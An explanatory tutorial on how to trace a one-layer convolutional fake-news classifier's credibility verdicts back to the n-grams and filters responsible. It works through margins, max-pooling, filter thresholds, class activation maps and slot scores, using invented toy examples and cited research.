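# How to Read Which Phrases a Convolutional Network Relies on When It Classifies News Credibility

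## How a convolutional network classifies a news article

Fake-news detection is the automatic sorting of news texts by credibility, usually into two classes, "fake" and "real". One of the simplest neural networks for the task is the one-layer convolutional network. It scores every n-gram in an article (a run of n consecutive words, so a trigram has three), keeps the highest scores, and adds them up to classify the article. Because there are so few steps, a person can work backwards from the classification to the phrases responsible, which is much harder with deeper networks. Whether those phrases have anything to do with credibility depends heavily on how the people who built the training data decided what counts as fake.

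Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, introduced this version of the network for single sentences, such as lines from film reviews, and it beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmarks. It has since been overtaken by large language models and by transformers, deeper networks that adjust each word's representation to the words around it. In baseline figures for the celebrity-news corpus GossipCop, reproduced in *KITE* by Patel and Jha (2026), a text-only convolutional network reaches 80.6% accuracy and the transformer BERT reaches 87.1%. *MANTIS* (2026), a more recent detector study, does not include a convolutional network among its baselines. Other studies still use one as a baseline, such as *SARC* by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), or as a test object for explanation, such as *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* by Siwek,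 Stankowski and Stodolski (2026).

### From words to filter scores

Each word enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Kim used 300 numbers per word and took the starting values from a ready-made set built from 100 billion words of Google News. In some variants, training also adjusted the embeddings. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was initially "good", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence, but it became "terrible" after training on film reviews. These similarities matter when reading the phrases a network relies on, because every filter gives similar scores to words with similar embeddings.

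A filter is a block of weights with the same shape as an n-gram. For trigrams and 300-number embeddings that makes 900 weights. The score that filter $j$ gives to the n-gram starting at word $i$ is its activation:

$$a_{ij} = \mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{u}_i + b_j$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the n-gram's embeddings laid end to end, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the filter's weights, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The dot means the network multiplies each number in $\mathbf{u}_i$ by the weight in the same place in $\mathbf{f}_j$ and sums the products. Each word position has its own 300 weights, so "not a hoax" and "a hoax not" get different activations.

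The same filter slides along the whole text and produces an activation for each n-gram of length $\ell$, of which an article of $n$ words contains $n - \ell + 1$. Kim used 100 filters each for n-grams of three, four and five words. Training determines which phrases each filter scores highly by adjusting all the weights together so that the verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) describes a trained filter as a detector for a specific class of n-grams.

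Two operations then reduce each filter's long row of activations to one number. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative activation with zero. Max-pooling keeps the highest value in the row and drops the rest. What remains is the filter's pooled value:

$$p_j = \max_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{ij}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i a_{ij}\right)$$

Published descriptions differ on whether ReLU comes before or after max pooling. Kim applies ReLU first, as do Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, pool first. The resulting value is the same either way, because ReLU never reverses the order of two activations. The order affects whether that value can be traced to a phrase only if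 a filter gives every n-gram in the article a negative activation. If ReLU comes first, all the n-grams then tie at zero, so the value can't be traced to a particular phrase. If pooling comes first, one n-gram still has the highest activation, but ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds nothing to the verdict.

### From filter scores to a verdict

The last layer is linear. For each class $k$ it multiplies every pooled value by an output weight $W_{kj}$, sums the products and adds a constant $c_k$:

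$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j + c_k$$

A function called softmax converts the two class scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{fake}}}}{e^{s_{\text{fake}}} + e^{s_{\text{real}}}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{s_{\text{fake}}}$ gives

$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}}$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin, and with two classes the probability depends on nothing else. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. If both class scores rise by the same amount, the verdict does not move. For this reason a filter's output weight for "fake" is not informative by itself: a filter with a weight of 3 for "fake" and 3 for "real" has no effect on anything. The margin written out filter by filter is

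$$m = \sum_j v_j\, p_j + c, \qquad v_j = W_{\text{fake},j} - W_{\text{real},j}, \quad c = c_{\text{fake}} - c_{\text{real}}$$

Each product $v_j p_j$ is filter $j$'s contribution to the margin. Pooled values are never negative, so the sign of $v_j$ determines the direction of that contribution. A filter with a positive $v_j$ either moves an article towards "fake" or has no effect.

A toy network with three trigram filters (the phrases and numbers are invented) makes the arithmetic concrete:

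| Highest-scoring trigram | Pooled value | Weight in the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shocking truth about" | 2.0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| "said on Tuesday" | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| "of the city" | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The contributions sum to 0.8. Adding the constant of −0.1 gives a margin of 0.7, so the network classifies the article as fake with a probability of 67%.

Some networks have one output score instead of two, and that score is already the margin, though its sign may be reversed. Others put extra layers between the pooled values and the output. In those networks, the margin is no longer a simple sum of what each filter adds, because one filter's effect depends on the others. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that the analysis by Jacovi and colleagues does not cover such networks.

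### What max-pooling discards

The sentences in Kim's benchmark datasets averaged at most 23 words. A 20-word sentence has 18 trigrams, so max-pooling keeps one of each trigram filter's 18 activations. A 750-word news article has 748 trigrams, 747 four-word n-grams and 746 five-word n-grams. Kim's 300 filters would compute 224,100 activations for it, and max-pooling would keep 300. Kalchbrenner and colleagues, writing about sentences, warned that this reduction can be excessive even for texts of moderate length.

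The network discards the position of each filter's winning phrase. "Shocking truth about" adds 1.8 to the margin in the toy example whether it appears in the headline, in the last paragraph, or inside a quotation that the article goes on to debunk. A five-word filter cannot cover both the phrase and a denial six words away, and no later step reconnects them. The network also discards the order in which different filters' winning phrases appeared.

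The network also discards how often a phrase appears. The second toy filter gives −1.2 to an article that attributes its facts with "said on Tuesday" once and the same score to one that does so nine times, though a human editor would probably consider the difference meaningful.

Every lower-scoring phrase is also discarded, even if its score is close to the highest. If one trigram has an activation of 2.0 and another 1.9, the second adds nothing through that filter. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, it has no influence on the classification unless it has the highest activation in some other filter. But if you delete the first trigram from the article, the second takes its place, and the filter's output falls only to 1.9.

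Other pooling methods use more than each filter's highest activation. Kalchbrenner and colleagues keep the $k$ highest activations of each filter in their original order, which preserves some information about repetition and sequence. Siwek and colleagues average all the activations of a filter, partly because they found averages more stable to explain. In a network like theirs, every n-gram contributes a little to the classification, and repetition affects the result. But no single phrase determines a pooled value, so a classification can be traced directly to a phrase only with max-pooling.

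### Where the labels "fake" and "real" come from

Training fits the network to whatever separates the two labelled groups of articles, so its classification can mean no more than the labels did. Most credibility labels come either from a fact-checker's ruling on a single claim or from a rating of a publisher's record, which is then applied to everything it publishes. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) survey the field's datasets in *Yesterday's News* and identify a third kind of label, based on experts' assessment of a whole article, but they find that dataset builders often blend it with one of the other two. In the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, for example, the ruling on one claim becomes the label of the entire article.

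Claim labels are more exact than publisher labels, but they take more work because somebody has to investigate each statement. Fact-checkers also pick statements that are checkable and already popular, so opinion and speculation mostly drop out. After setting aside articles without usable images, Patel and Jha had only 325 PolitiFact articles for training and testing together. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), by contrast, contains 713,534 articles from 194 news producers. It combines eight outside assessments of those producers, so each producer's ratings cover about 3,700 articles on average. This difference in work is the main reason most article-length corpora take their labels from the publisher. A better reason is that a publisher's whole output is more like the news a detector would have to classify in use than a collection of notorious falsehoods is.

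In *TI-CNN* (2018), Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a typical corpus of this sort. The 11,941 fake articles came from more than 240 websites, through a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and the 8,074 real ones came from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and similar papers. *Self-Supervised Claim Identification for Automated Fact Checking* (2021) uses the same Kaggle collection and notes that nobody had fact-checked its articles individually. In other datasets, some articles labelled fake because of the website they appeared on turned out to be true.

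Publisher labels rest on the assumption, stated by Verhoeven and colleagues, that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from an unreliable publisher. This is reasonable on average, but it doesn't establish whether a given article is factual, since unreliable outlets mix in sound reporting to look trustworthy and reliable ones run sensational pieces to attract readers. Claim labels cause a different problem when they are applied to a whole article. A text with forty true sentences and one blatant lie is labeled fake as a whole, and nothing in the training data marks which sentence is false.

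### Explaining a verdict, explaining a model

Jacovi and colleagues use "prediction interpretability" for explaining why a trained network classified a particular article as fake, and "model interpretability" for explaining what the network responds to in general. The toy table above is a prediction-level explanation because it accounts for the classification of one article. A model-level explanation of the same network would describe each filter by the phrases it scores highest across thousands of articles.

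A general description of a filter and an explanation of a single article cannot replace each other. The article may contain none of the phrases that the filter scores highest overall, in which case the filter's pooled value comes from a weaker phrase that the general description would not mention. Siwek and colleagues also caution that their explanations of single articles do not describe the classifier as a whole.

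Either kind of explanation can be judged on its faithfulness or its plausibility, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Explanations of news classifications can easily have one quality without the other. Most readers would accept "shocking truth about" as a reason to distrust an article, but a fragment of a photo credit would look like a malfunction, even if it had moved the margin more than any other phrase.

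Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the confusion with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because they learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor people's opinion of an explanation's quality is evidence of faithfulness. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere.

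Measuring it is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can change between tasks or models. The one-layer network is an easier case than most, because its contributions add up exactly to the margin once the constant is included, and anyone can check the sum. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting that a model is interpretable by design without testing it. Researchers had made the same claim about attention, the mechanism by which transformers weight one word against another, and later tests cast doubt on that claim.

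## Tracing one verdict back to its phrases

A network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and a linear output computes each phrase's contribution to the verdict as it produces its output. A short program can read these contributions directly, so they don't have to be estimated.

### The algorithm

The program runs the trained network once on the article and saves every activation. It then takes four steps:

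1. Multiply each filter's pooled value $p_j$ by its margin weight $v_j$ to get the filter's contribution.
2. Rank the filters from the most positive contribution (towards "fake") to the most negative (towards "real").
3. For each filter near either end of the ranking, find the position of the highest activation, $i^*_j = \arg\max_i a_{ij}$.
4. Read off the n-gram that starts at that position.

*Machine Learning for Detection of Fake News* (O'Brien, 2018), an MIT master's thesis, applied a version of this to articles cut off at 1,000 words, using a network with 128 trigram filters. O'Brien's program finds the position by searching a filter's 998 activations for the one that equals the pooled value. Saving the position during pooling gives the same answer with less work.

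Dropout can make the calculated contributions wrong. This training technique sets a random share of the pooled values to zero so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them, and it has to be off during a trace. Kim drops half the pooled values in training and then halves the output weights for use on new texts. A program that uses the unhalved weights will double every contribution. The phrases will still rank in the same order, but their contributions will no longer add up to the margin.

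They should add up exactly, because max-pooling passes on one activation per filter without mixing it with any other, and that activation depends only on the words in one n-gram. The output layer then just adds. For the filters with a positive pooled value, the whole calculation is

$$m = \sum_{j:\,p_j>0} v_j\left(\mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{u}_{i^*_j} + b_j\right) + c$$

Each contribution in this sum depends only on its own filter. If the contributions and the constant $c$ don't add up to the network's margin (apart from rounding), the program has a bug.

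This sum fails for networks with a non-linear layer before the output. For those networks, Jacovi and colleagues point to gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented eight-word text, "They are hiding everything, a spokesman said Monday", and an invented network with three trigram filters. The text has six trigrams. Bold marks the highest activation in each column.

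| Trigram | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| they are hiding | 1.1 | **1.0** | −0.9 |
| are hiding everything | **2.5** | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| hiding everything a | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| everything a spokesman | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| a spokesman said | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| spokesman said Monday | −1.2 | −0.5 | **1.5** |

The margin weights are +0.8 for filter A, +0.5 for B and −0.6 for C, and the constant is −0.4. The contributions are therefore:

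- "are hiding everything": 0.8 × 2.5 = +2.0
- "they are hiding": 0.5 × 1.0 = +0.5
- "spokesman said Monday": −0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9

They sum to 1.6. Adding the constant gives a margin of 1.2, which makes the probability of "fake" about 0.77.

Readers understand percentage points better than margins, but a phrase's contribution to the margin has no fixed value in percentage points because the curve from margin to probability is not a straight line. Starting from the constant alone, filter B's +0.5 raises the probability from 40% to 52%, a gain of 12 points. If filter A's +2.0 is added first, the same +0.5 raises it from 83% to 89%, a gain of only 6.

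### Why the ranking should use the margin

Suppose the filters in the example have these output weights for the two classes:

| Filter | Weight for "fake" | Weight for "real" | Added to "fake" score | Added to "real" score | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.75 | −1.25 | +2.0 |
| B | +1.4 | +0.9 | +1.40 | +0.90 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.30 | +1.20 | −0.9 |

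Ranking the filters by the "fake" score alone puts B at the top, although A moves the verdict four times as much. Worse, it makes C look like mild evidence for "fake" when C is the only filter that pushes the article towards "real".

*The Language of Fake News* (O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues, 2018) ranked filters by their effect on one class score at a time, once for "fake" and once for "real", and traced the top 20 filters for each article. This may have distorted the rankings only slightly compared with using the margin, the difference between the two scores. When a two-class softmax network trains, each update changes a filter's two output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays constant unless some extra rule constrains the weights. In WildML's *Implementing a CNN for Text Classification in TensorFlow*, a tutorial that O'Brien's thesis cites for its network design,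 the starting weights are random numbers mostly within 0.1 of zero. If training moves the weights well beyond that, each pair ends up nearly equal and opposite, and the rankings by one class score and by the margin mostly agree. But nobody can know whether this holds for a particular network without checking it, and the margin takes only one subtraction per filter.

### Zeros, ties and repeated winners

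If a filter's pooled value is zero, the trace should return no phrase for it. But when ReLU is applied before pooling and all the filter's activations are zero, a search for the position of the pooled value matches every position, and most software returns the first. The explanation then includes the opening words of the article even though the filter contributed nothing. This can easily happen when the program must always return a fixed number of filters. If it has to list 20 filters that favour "real" and only 12 have negative contributions, the other eight places go to filters that did nothing or that favoured "fake". Discarding zero contributions before ranking and accepting a shorter list avoids this problem.

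Real ties also occur. If "said on Tuesday" appears nine times, all nine occurrences have the same activation, and any of them could be the source of the pooled value. The explanation should mark all nine, because marking only the earliest would suggest that its sentence matters more than the others.

Programs often pad shorter texts to a common length with a placeholder token, as the WildML code does. A 400-word article padded to 1,000 words has 598 trigrams made up entirely of padding. If a filter gives padding a higher activation than any trigram in the article, the trace leads to padding instead of a phrase. In a product review that Jacovi and colleagues use as an illustration, three of the ten filters have winning n-grams that include padding. These contributions belong in the sum, but listing them next to the constant is clearer than listing them among the phrases.

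A phrase can also win several filters, and then a list ordered by filter understates or overstates it. Imagine a trigram that wins three filters with contributions of +0.9, +0.8 and +0.7. None of these would beat a rival phrase with a single contribution of +2.0, yet together they come to +2.4. The opposite can happen too. In the same product review, the fragment "fits perfectly", preceded by a placeholder for an unknown word, wins a filter that favours "positive" with an activation of about 4.1 and a filter that favours "negative" with about 0.9. A program that ranks filters could show this fragment as evidence for both classes. The remedy is to add up all the contributions that trace back to the same n-gram, and only then rank:

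$$C(i) = \sum_{j:\, i^*_j = i} v_j\, p_j$$

Here the sum covers only filters of the same width, since n-grams of different lengths can start at the same word. Kim's network has widths of three, four and five, so one striking passage can appear in the list several times as slightly different n-grams. For this reason, O'Brien kept only the trigram filters and lost less than half a percent of accuracy. Neighbouring trigrams can still overlap, as "they are hiding" and "are hiding everything" do in the example above. Because contributions add, a program can merge the two and report an exact contribution of +2.5 for "they are hiding everything".

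### Phrases that win because nothing scored higher

Max-pooling returns a value for every filter, even if nothing in the article activates that filter strongly. Six of the ten filters in the small network used for the product review favour "negative". Although the review is full of praise, max-pooling still selected a phrase for each of those six, and for one of them the phrase was "looking and offers".

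Jacovi and colleagues therefore divide the n-grams that survive max-pooling into deliberate and accidental ones. A deliberate n-gram survives because its filter gave it a high activation, which probably means it is informative about the class. An accidental n-gram has a low activation and survives only because no other n-gram in the text scored higher. To separate the two kinds, Jacovi and colleagues look for a filter threshold, the activation below which a filter's pooled value carries little information about the verdict.

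They find it by running the network on many texts. For each text they record the filter's pooled value and whether the network's verdict matches the class that the filter favours, which with two classes is given by the sign of $v_j$. The purity of a candidate threshold $t$ is the share of matches among the texts whose pooled value is at least $t$:

$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } p_j \ge t \text{ and a matching verdict}}{\text{number of texts with } p_j \ge t}$$

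The filter threshold is the lowest $t$ with a high enough purity, and Jacovi and colleagues found that 0.75 worked well. Suppose a filter that favours "fake" has the following record on eight articles (invented numbers):

| Candidate threshold | Articles at or above it | Of these, classified as fake | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
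| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |

The threshold is 1.4, so a pooled value of 1.6 from this filter would count as deliberate and one of 0.7 as accidental. The calculation uses the network's own verdicts, right or wrong, because the aim is to explain the network.

To test the idea, Jacovi and colleagues changed the network to set any pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. If those values had carried useful information, accuracy should have fallen. On a dataset of about 10,000 short film reviews, with a purity of 0.75, the change removed about 44% of the pooled values and accuracy rose slightly. Results on Amazon reviews of electronic products were similar. One filter in the film-review network was almost useless, since its threshold removed 99.99% of its values.

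This is good evidence that a trace can leave out many of the surviving n-grams and still show most of what the network uses to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about any particular verdict, because accuracy is an average, and some verdicts may have flipped from right to wrong while others flipped the other way.

Thresholds also make the explanation inexact, because values below the threshold still contributed to the original network's margin. If filter B in the worked example had a threshold of 1.3, its phrase "they are hiding" would drop out of the list. The remaining items would add up to a margin of 0.7 and a probability of 67%, but the network gave 77%. An accurate display would include a line such as "phrases below threshold: +0.5" so that the total still matches.

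Jacovi and colleagues also recommend choosing the purity level separately for each model and dataset, rather than always using 0.75. They warn that in a network with more filters, each filter agrees less closely with the final verdict, so the same purity removes more values. The purity of an uninformative filter also depends on the balance of the classes. Their film reviews were half positive and half negative, so such a filter would have a purity of about 0.5. In the news corpus that Yang and colleagues used, 60% of the articles were fake. If the network's verdicts have the same balance as the labels, an uninformative filter that favours "fake" would have a purity of about 0.6, and one that favours "real" about 0.4. A purity of 0.75 is then much easier to reach for phrases that favour "fake" than for those that favour "real".

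### From a 20-word review to a 1,000-word article

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that their findings apply to any network that uses max-pooling over the whole input, but they tested the thresholds only on reviews. A trigram filter has 18 candidate phrases in a film review of average length and 998 in a 1,000-word article. The claims that follow are inferences from that difference.

Suppose that one trigram in a hundred scores above a certain filter's threshold, and that trigrams are independent. The chance that a text of $N$ trigrams contains at least one that scores this high is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 17% for the review and above 99.9% for the article. If only one trigram in a thousand scores that high, the chance is 2% for the review and 63% for the article. Real trigrams overlap and share a topic, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the chance would still be higher for the article.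 If the thresholds were the same as in the reviews, nearly all filters would have at least one high-scoring n-gram in a long article.

Thresholds for a news classifier have to be fitted on news, and the accuracy test has to be repeated. A high activation that occurs in nearly every article is weak evidence for the verdict, so its purity will be low, and a threshold fitted to articles will be higher. Training on articles will also produce different filters, because a filter that responds to something in every text does little to separate the classes. These effects pull in different directions, so the 44% figure could be much higher or much lower for news.

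Long articles also make the raw contribution a less natural measure. It compares the article with an imaginary text in which the filter's pooled value is zero, and among 998 trigrams there is nearly always something that scores above zero. A more useful comparison is often with the average article. If $\bar{p}_j$ is filter $j$'s average pooled value and $\bar{m}$ is the average margin, then

$$m = \bar{m} + \sum_j v_j\,(p_j - \bar{p}_j)$$

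This is just as exact as the original sum, but it can reorder the list. If filter A in the worked example averages 2.4 across a large set of articles, filter B 0.2 and filter C 1.5, the average margin is 0.72. Filter A contributed +2.0 to this article's margin but accounts for only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the article's difference from the average. Filter B accounts for 0.40 and filter C for none. "Are hiding everything" contributed the most to the score, but "they are hiding" better explains why this article scored higher than average.

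With so many candidates, the runner-up's activation may also be close to the winner's. Printing each filter's runner-up and its activation takes little extra work, and it lets the reader see when a supposedly decisive phrase has a near equal elsewhere in the article. O'Brien notes that the trace alone does not show whether removing a phrase would change the label.

### Several convolutional layers

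A deeper network stacks convolutional layers. Filters in the upper layers receive the outputs of the layer below instead of word embeddings, so an activation at the top depends on a wider stretch of text, combined through several rounds of ReLU. The position of the highest activation is as easy to find as before, but it no longer corresponds to a single n-gram that a filter scored directly, and its activation can't be split among the words as a simple sum.

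The usual substitute is class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced to show which parts of a photograph led a network to its label. It applies to networks that average each filter's final activations instead of keeping the highest. If $F_{tj}$ is the activation of filter $j$ at position $t$ in the last convolutional layer, the map for class $k$ gives each position the score

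$$M_k(t) = \sum_j W_{kj}\, F_{tj}$$

In a text with $T$ positions, the class score is then the average of the map plus a constant:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_k(t) + c_k$$

Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy. The map adds the same terms as trace-back but groups them by position instead of by filter. The margin is preferable to a single class score here for the same reasons as before, so the most informative map for a news verdict is $M_{\text{fake}}(t) - M_{\text{real}}(t)$.

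Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, use this method to explain FAKE-CLF, a classifier they trained to separate "biased" articles from "legitimate" ones. It has three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of width five, followed by averaging and a softmax output. They pad the text at every layer so that the last layer has one position for each token (a word or punctuation mark). Each token therefore gets a positive or negative score in the map for each class.

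The score printed over a word in FAKE-CLF can depend on the six tokens before it and the six after it, as well as the word itself. A position in the first layer covers five tokens. Each further layer of width five adds two tokens on either side, so the second layer covers nine and the third covers 13. A general formula by Araujo and colleagues, which the tutorial site AI Summer reproduces, gives the same result.

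The tokens in the middle of this window usually matter most. Of the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 routes from the 13 tokens through the three layers to one final position, 19 start at the central token and only one starts at each of the outermost tokens. But the weights along those routes can differ greatly, so the counts show only a tendency and can't be used to divide the score among the tokens. The map therefore shows exactly how much each position adds to the verdict, but only roughly which words are responsible.

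This vagueness affects the word lists that Guélorget and colleagues draw from the maps by averaging each adjective's and adverb's scores over all its occurrences. "Disgusting" averages 61.5 towards "biased" over 231 occurrences, and "entire" averages 41.5 over 2,246. "Emily", which their software mistook for an adverb, is near the opposite end, at −60.8 over 72 occurrences. The network may treat the name as a sign of legitimate news, or "Emily" may tend to appear within six tokens of something else that lowers the score. An average over positions can't separate these explanations, but in a one-layer network the trace would at least narrow the source to a few adjacent words.

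Averaging also changes what kind of evidence affects the verdict. Zhou and colleagues point out that it rewards a network for responding to every relevant region, not only the most telling one. They trained the same image network with averaging and with max-pooling. The classification errors were nearly equal, at 35.0% and 35.6% respectively, but the averaging version located objects better. Averaging also makes a single phrase count for less in a longer news article. One position in a 1,000-token article has a fiftieth of the weight of one in a 20-token review.

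A network with several layers can use max-pooling instead, an option Guélorget and colleagues mention. The contributions of its final filters then add up exactly to the margin, as in the one-layer case, but each contribution traces back to a 13-token window.

Class activation mapping also works on transformers, but it is even less certain which words produced a score. Lee (2022), in *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, applies the same formula to BERT's output, where the window behind each score is the entire input. Lee colours the highest-scoring 10% of words red, so, as with a fixed quota of filters, some words are highlighted even in an article where no score stands out.

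## Working out what a single filter detects

A trace shows which phrase a filter picked from one article. The filter picks other phrases from other articles, so you need a whole corpus to work out what it detects in general.

### Listing the top-scoring phrases

The usual method is to run the network over a large set of texts, rank the n-grams by how strongly they activate the filter, and list the top ten or twenty. A person then reads the list and tries to name what the phrases have in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) borrowed this method from image research and applied it to a network that rated the politeness of requests on Wikipedia. One unit's list included "nice work so far on your rewrite" and "hey, good work on the new pages", which suggests that the unit responds to praise.

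*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) shows each filter's n-grams as a word cloud instead of a list. The cloud contains only n-grams that max-pooling selected in at least one training text, and larger type means a higher activation. The cloud for one two-word filter includes "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

A cruder summary takes the n-gram that wins a filter's pooling in each text, splits these n-grams into words, drops stop words such as "the" and "by", and lists the most frequent words that remain. The list is short and easy to read, but it loses word order. It also gives a phrase that won with an activation of 0.1 the same weight as one that won with 5.0, unless a filter threshold removes the weak winners first. Words that are common everywhere rank high whether or not the filter responds to them. Lists of stop words also often include "not", which can strongly affect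 a filter's activation.

All these summaries depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, listed the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in BERT, using four collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels fitted neither description. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the 25 neurons they examined.

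Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of sentences for individual neurons, but also in 82% of the lists for random combinations of neurons. For sentences drawn at random, the figure was 14%. A pattern in a unit's list is therefore weak evidence that the unit specialises in that pattern.

Filters in a one-layer convolutional network are simpler than BERT's neurons. A filter's activation for a trigram depends only on those three words, so any two trigrams rank in the same order in every corpus. But a corpus contains only some of the trigrams that a filter would score highly. A list of top trigrams from articles about the 2016 US election will be full of campaign phrases, even if phrases about vaccines would activate the filter just as strongly. Running the same filter over a second corpus is an easy way to check for this.

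### Splitting an activation into slot scores

A list of phrases also leaves open which words in them matter. Because a filter has a separate block of weights for each word position, or slot, its activation splits exactly into one part per word. If $\mathbf{f}_j^{(k)}$ is the block of filter $j$ for slot $k$, and $\mathbf{w}_{i+k-1}$ is the embedding of the word in that slot, then

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{f}_j^{(k)} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{i+k-1} + b_j$$

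Each product in the sum is a slot score. Jacovi and colleagues leave out the bias $b_j$ when they compare phrases, since it adds the same amount to all of them. These are some of the highest-scoring trigrams for one filter in their network for reviews of electronic products:

| Trigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
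| isolation proves invaluable | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| still near perfect | 1.58 | 0.40 | 3.62 | 5.60 |
| still working great | 1.58 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 5.45 |
| works as good | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |

"Perfect" contributes more than half of the total for "still working perfect". "Still" scores 1.58 in slot 1 whatever words follow it, because a slot score depends only on the word and its position. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a trigram filter therefore has 60,000 slot scores, which determine its activation for all 8 trillion possible trigrams.

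This simplicity also limits what one filter can do. If "not" lowers the activation by 3 in slot 2, it does so whether the next word is "useful" or "useless". A single filter can't represent that "not useful" is criticism while "not useless" is faint praise.

We can also use slot scores to divide a traced phrase's contribution among its words. Each word's share is its slot score times the filter's margin weight $v_j$, and the bias contributes the remaining $v_j b_j$. A slot score of zero has no special meaning, because adding 1 to every score in slot 1 and subtracting 1 from the bias would leave every activation unchanged. A score is therefore informative only when compared with other words' scores in the same slot.

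### Phrases that occur and phrases that could

Since slot scores add up, the trigram with the highest possible activation combines the highest-scoring word for each slot. For the filter in the table, these words are "saves" (2.52), "delight" (2.29) and "invaluable" (4.19). Together they score 9.00, but nobody writes "saves delight invaluable". The highest-scoring trigram in the reviews, "still working perfect", scores 29% less. Jacovi and colleagues found an average gap of 30% across all the filters in this network.

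The top-scoring words for a slot can also be very odd. The word "crt", an old type of screen, ranks second in slot 1, and "dhcp", a networking term, ranks fourth in slot 2. Most of the top words for each slot appear in none of the filter's top phrases. This happens because training corrects the filter's weights using only the n-grams that max-pooling selects. If "crt" never appears next to other high-scoring words, its trigrams are hardly ever selected, and nothing in training pushes its score down. Jacovi and colleagues call such a score essentially random.

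A description of this filter based on its best words would therefore describe a phrase that never appears in its input and is partly noise. Looking beyond real text can still be useful, though. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and used optimisation to construct five-word inputs that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best phrase in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The constructed input reached 13.32 and contained words for both horses and motorcycles, which revealed a response to motorcycle words that the corpus search had missed.

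Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation means a better description. The example of "crt" gives good reason to doubt this for filters with max-pooling. Phrases that occur in news show what a filter does when it classifies news, and artificial phrases show how it could be manipulated. Jacovi and colleagues point out that inserting a few nonsense n-grams into a text could push activations far beyond their normal range and perhaps change the classification, but they did not test this.

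### Several families of phrases in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues propose two reasons why real phrases fall so far short of the maximum. A filter may detect several families of phrases, each relying on different slots. Or a slot may serve to rule out certain words, so that it matters little which of the remaining words fills it.

Grammar alone would also produce a gap. A corpus contains a tiny fraction of all word combinations, so even a filter with random weights would score its best real trigram below its best possible one. The gap is therefore not evidence for either proposal, and support for them has to come from the examples that Jacovi and colleagues found when they looked for each directly.

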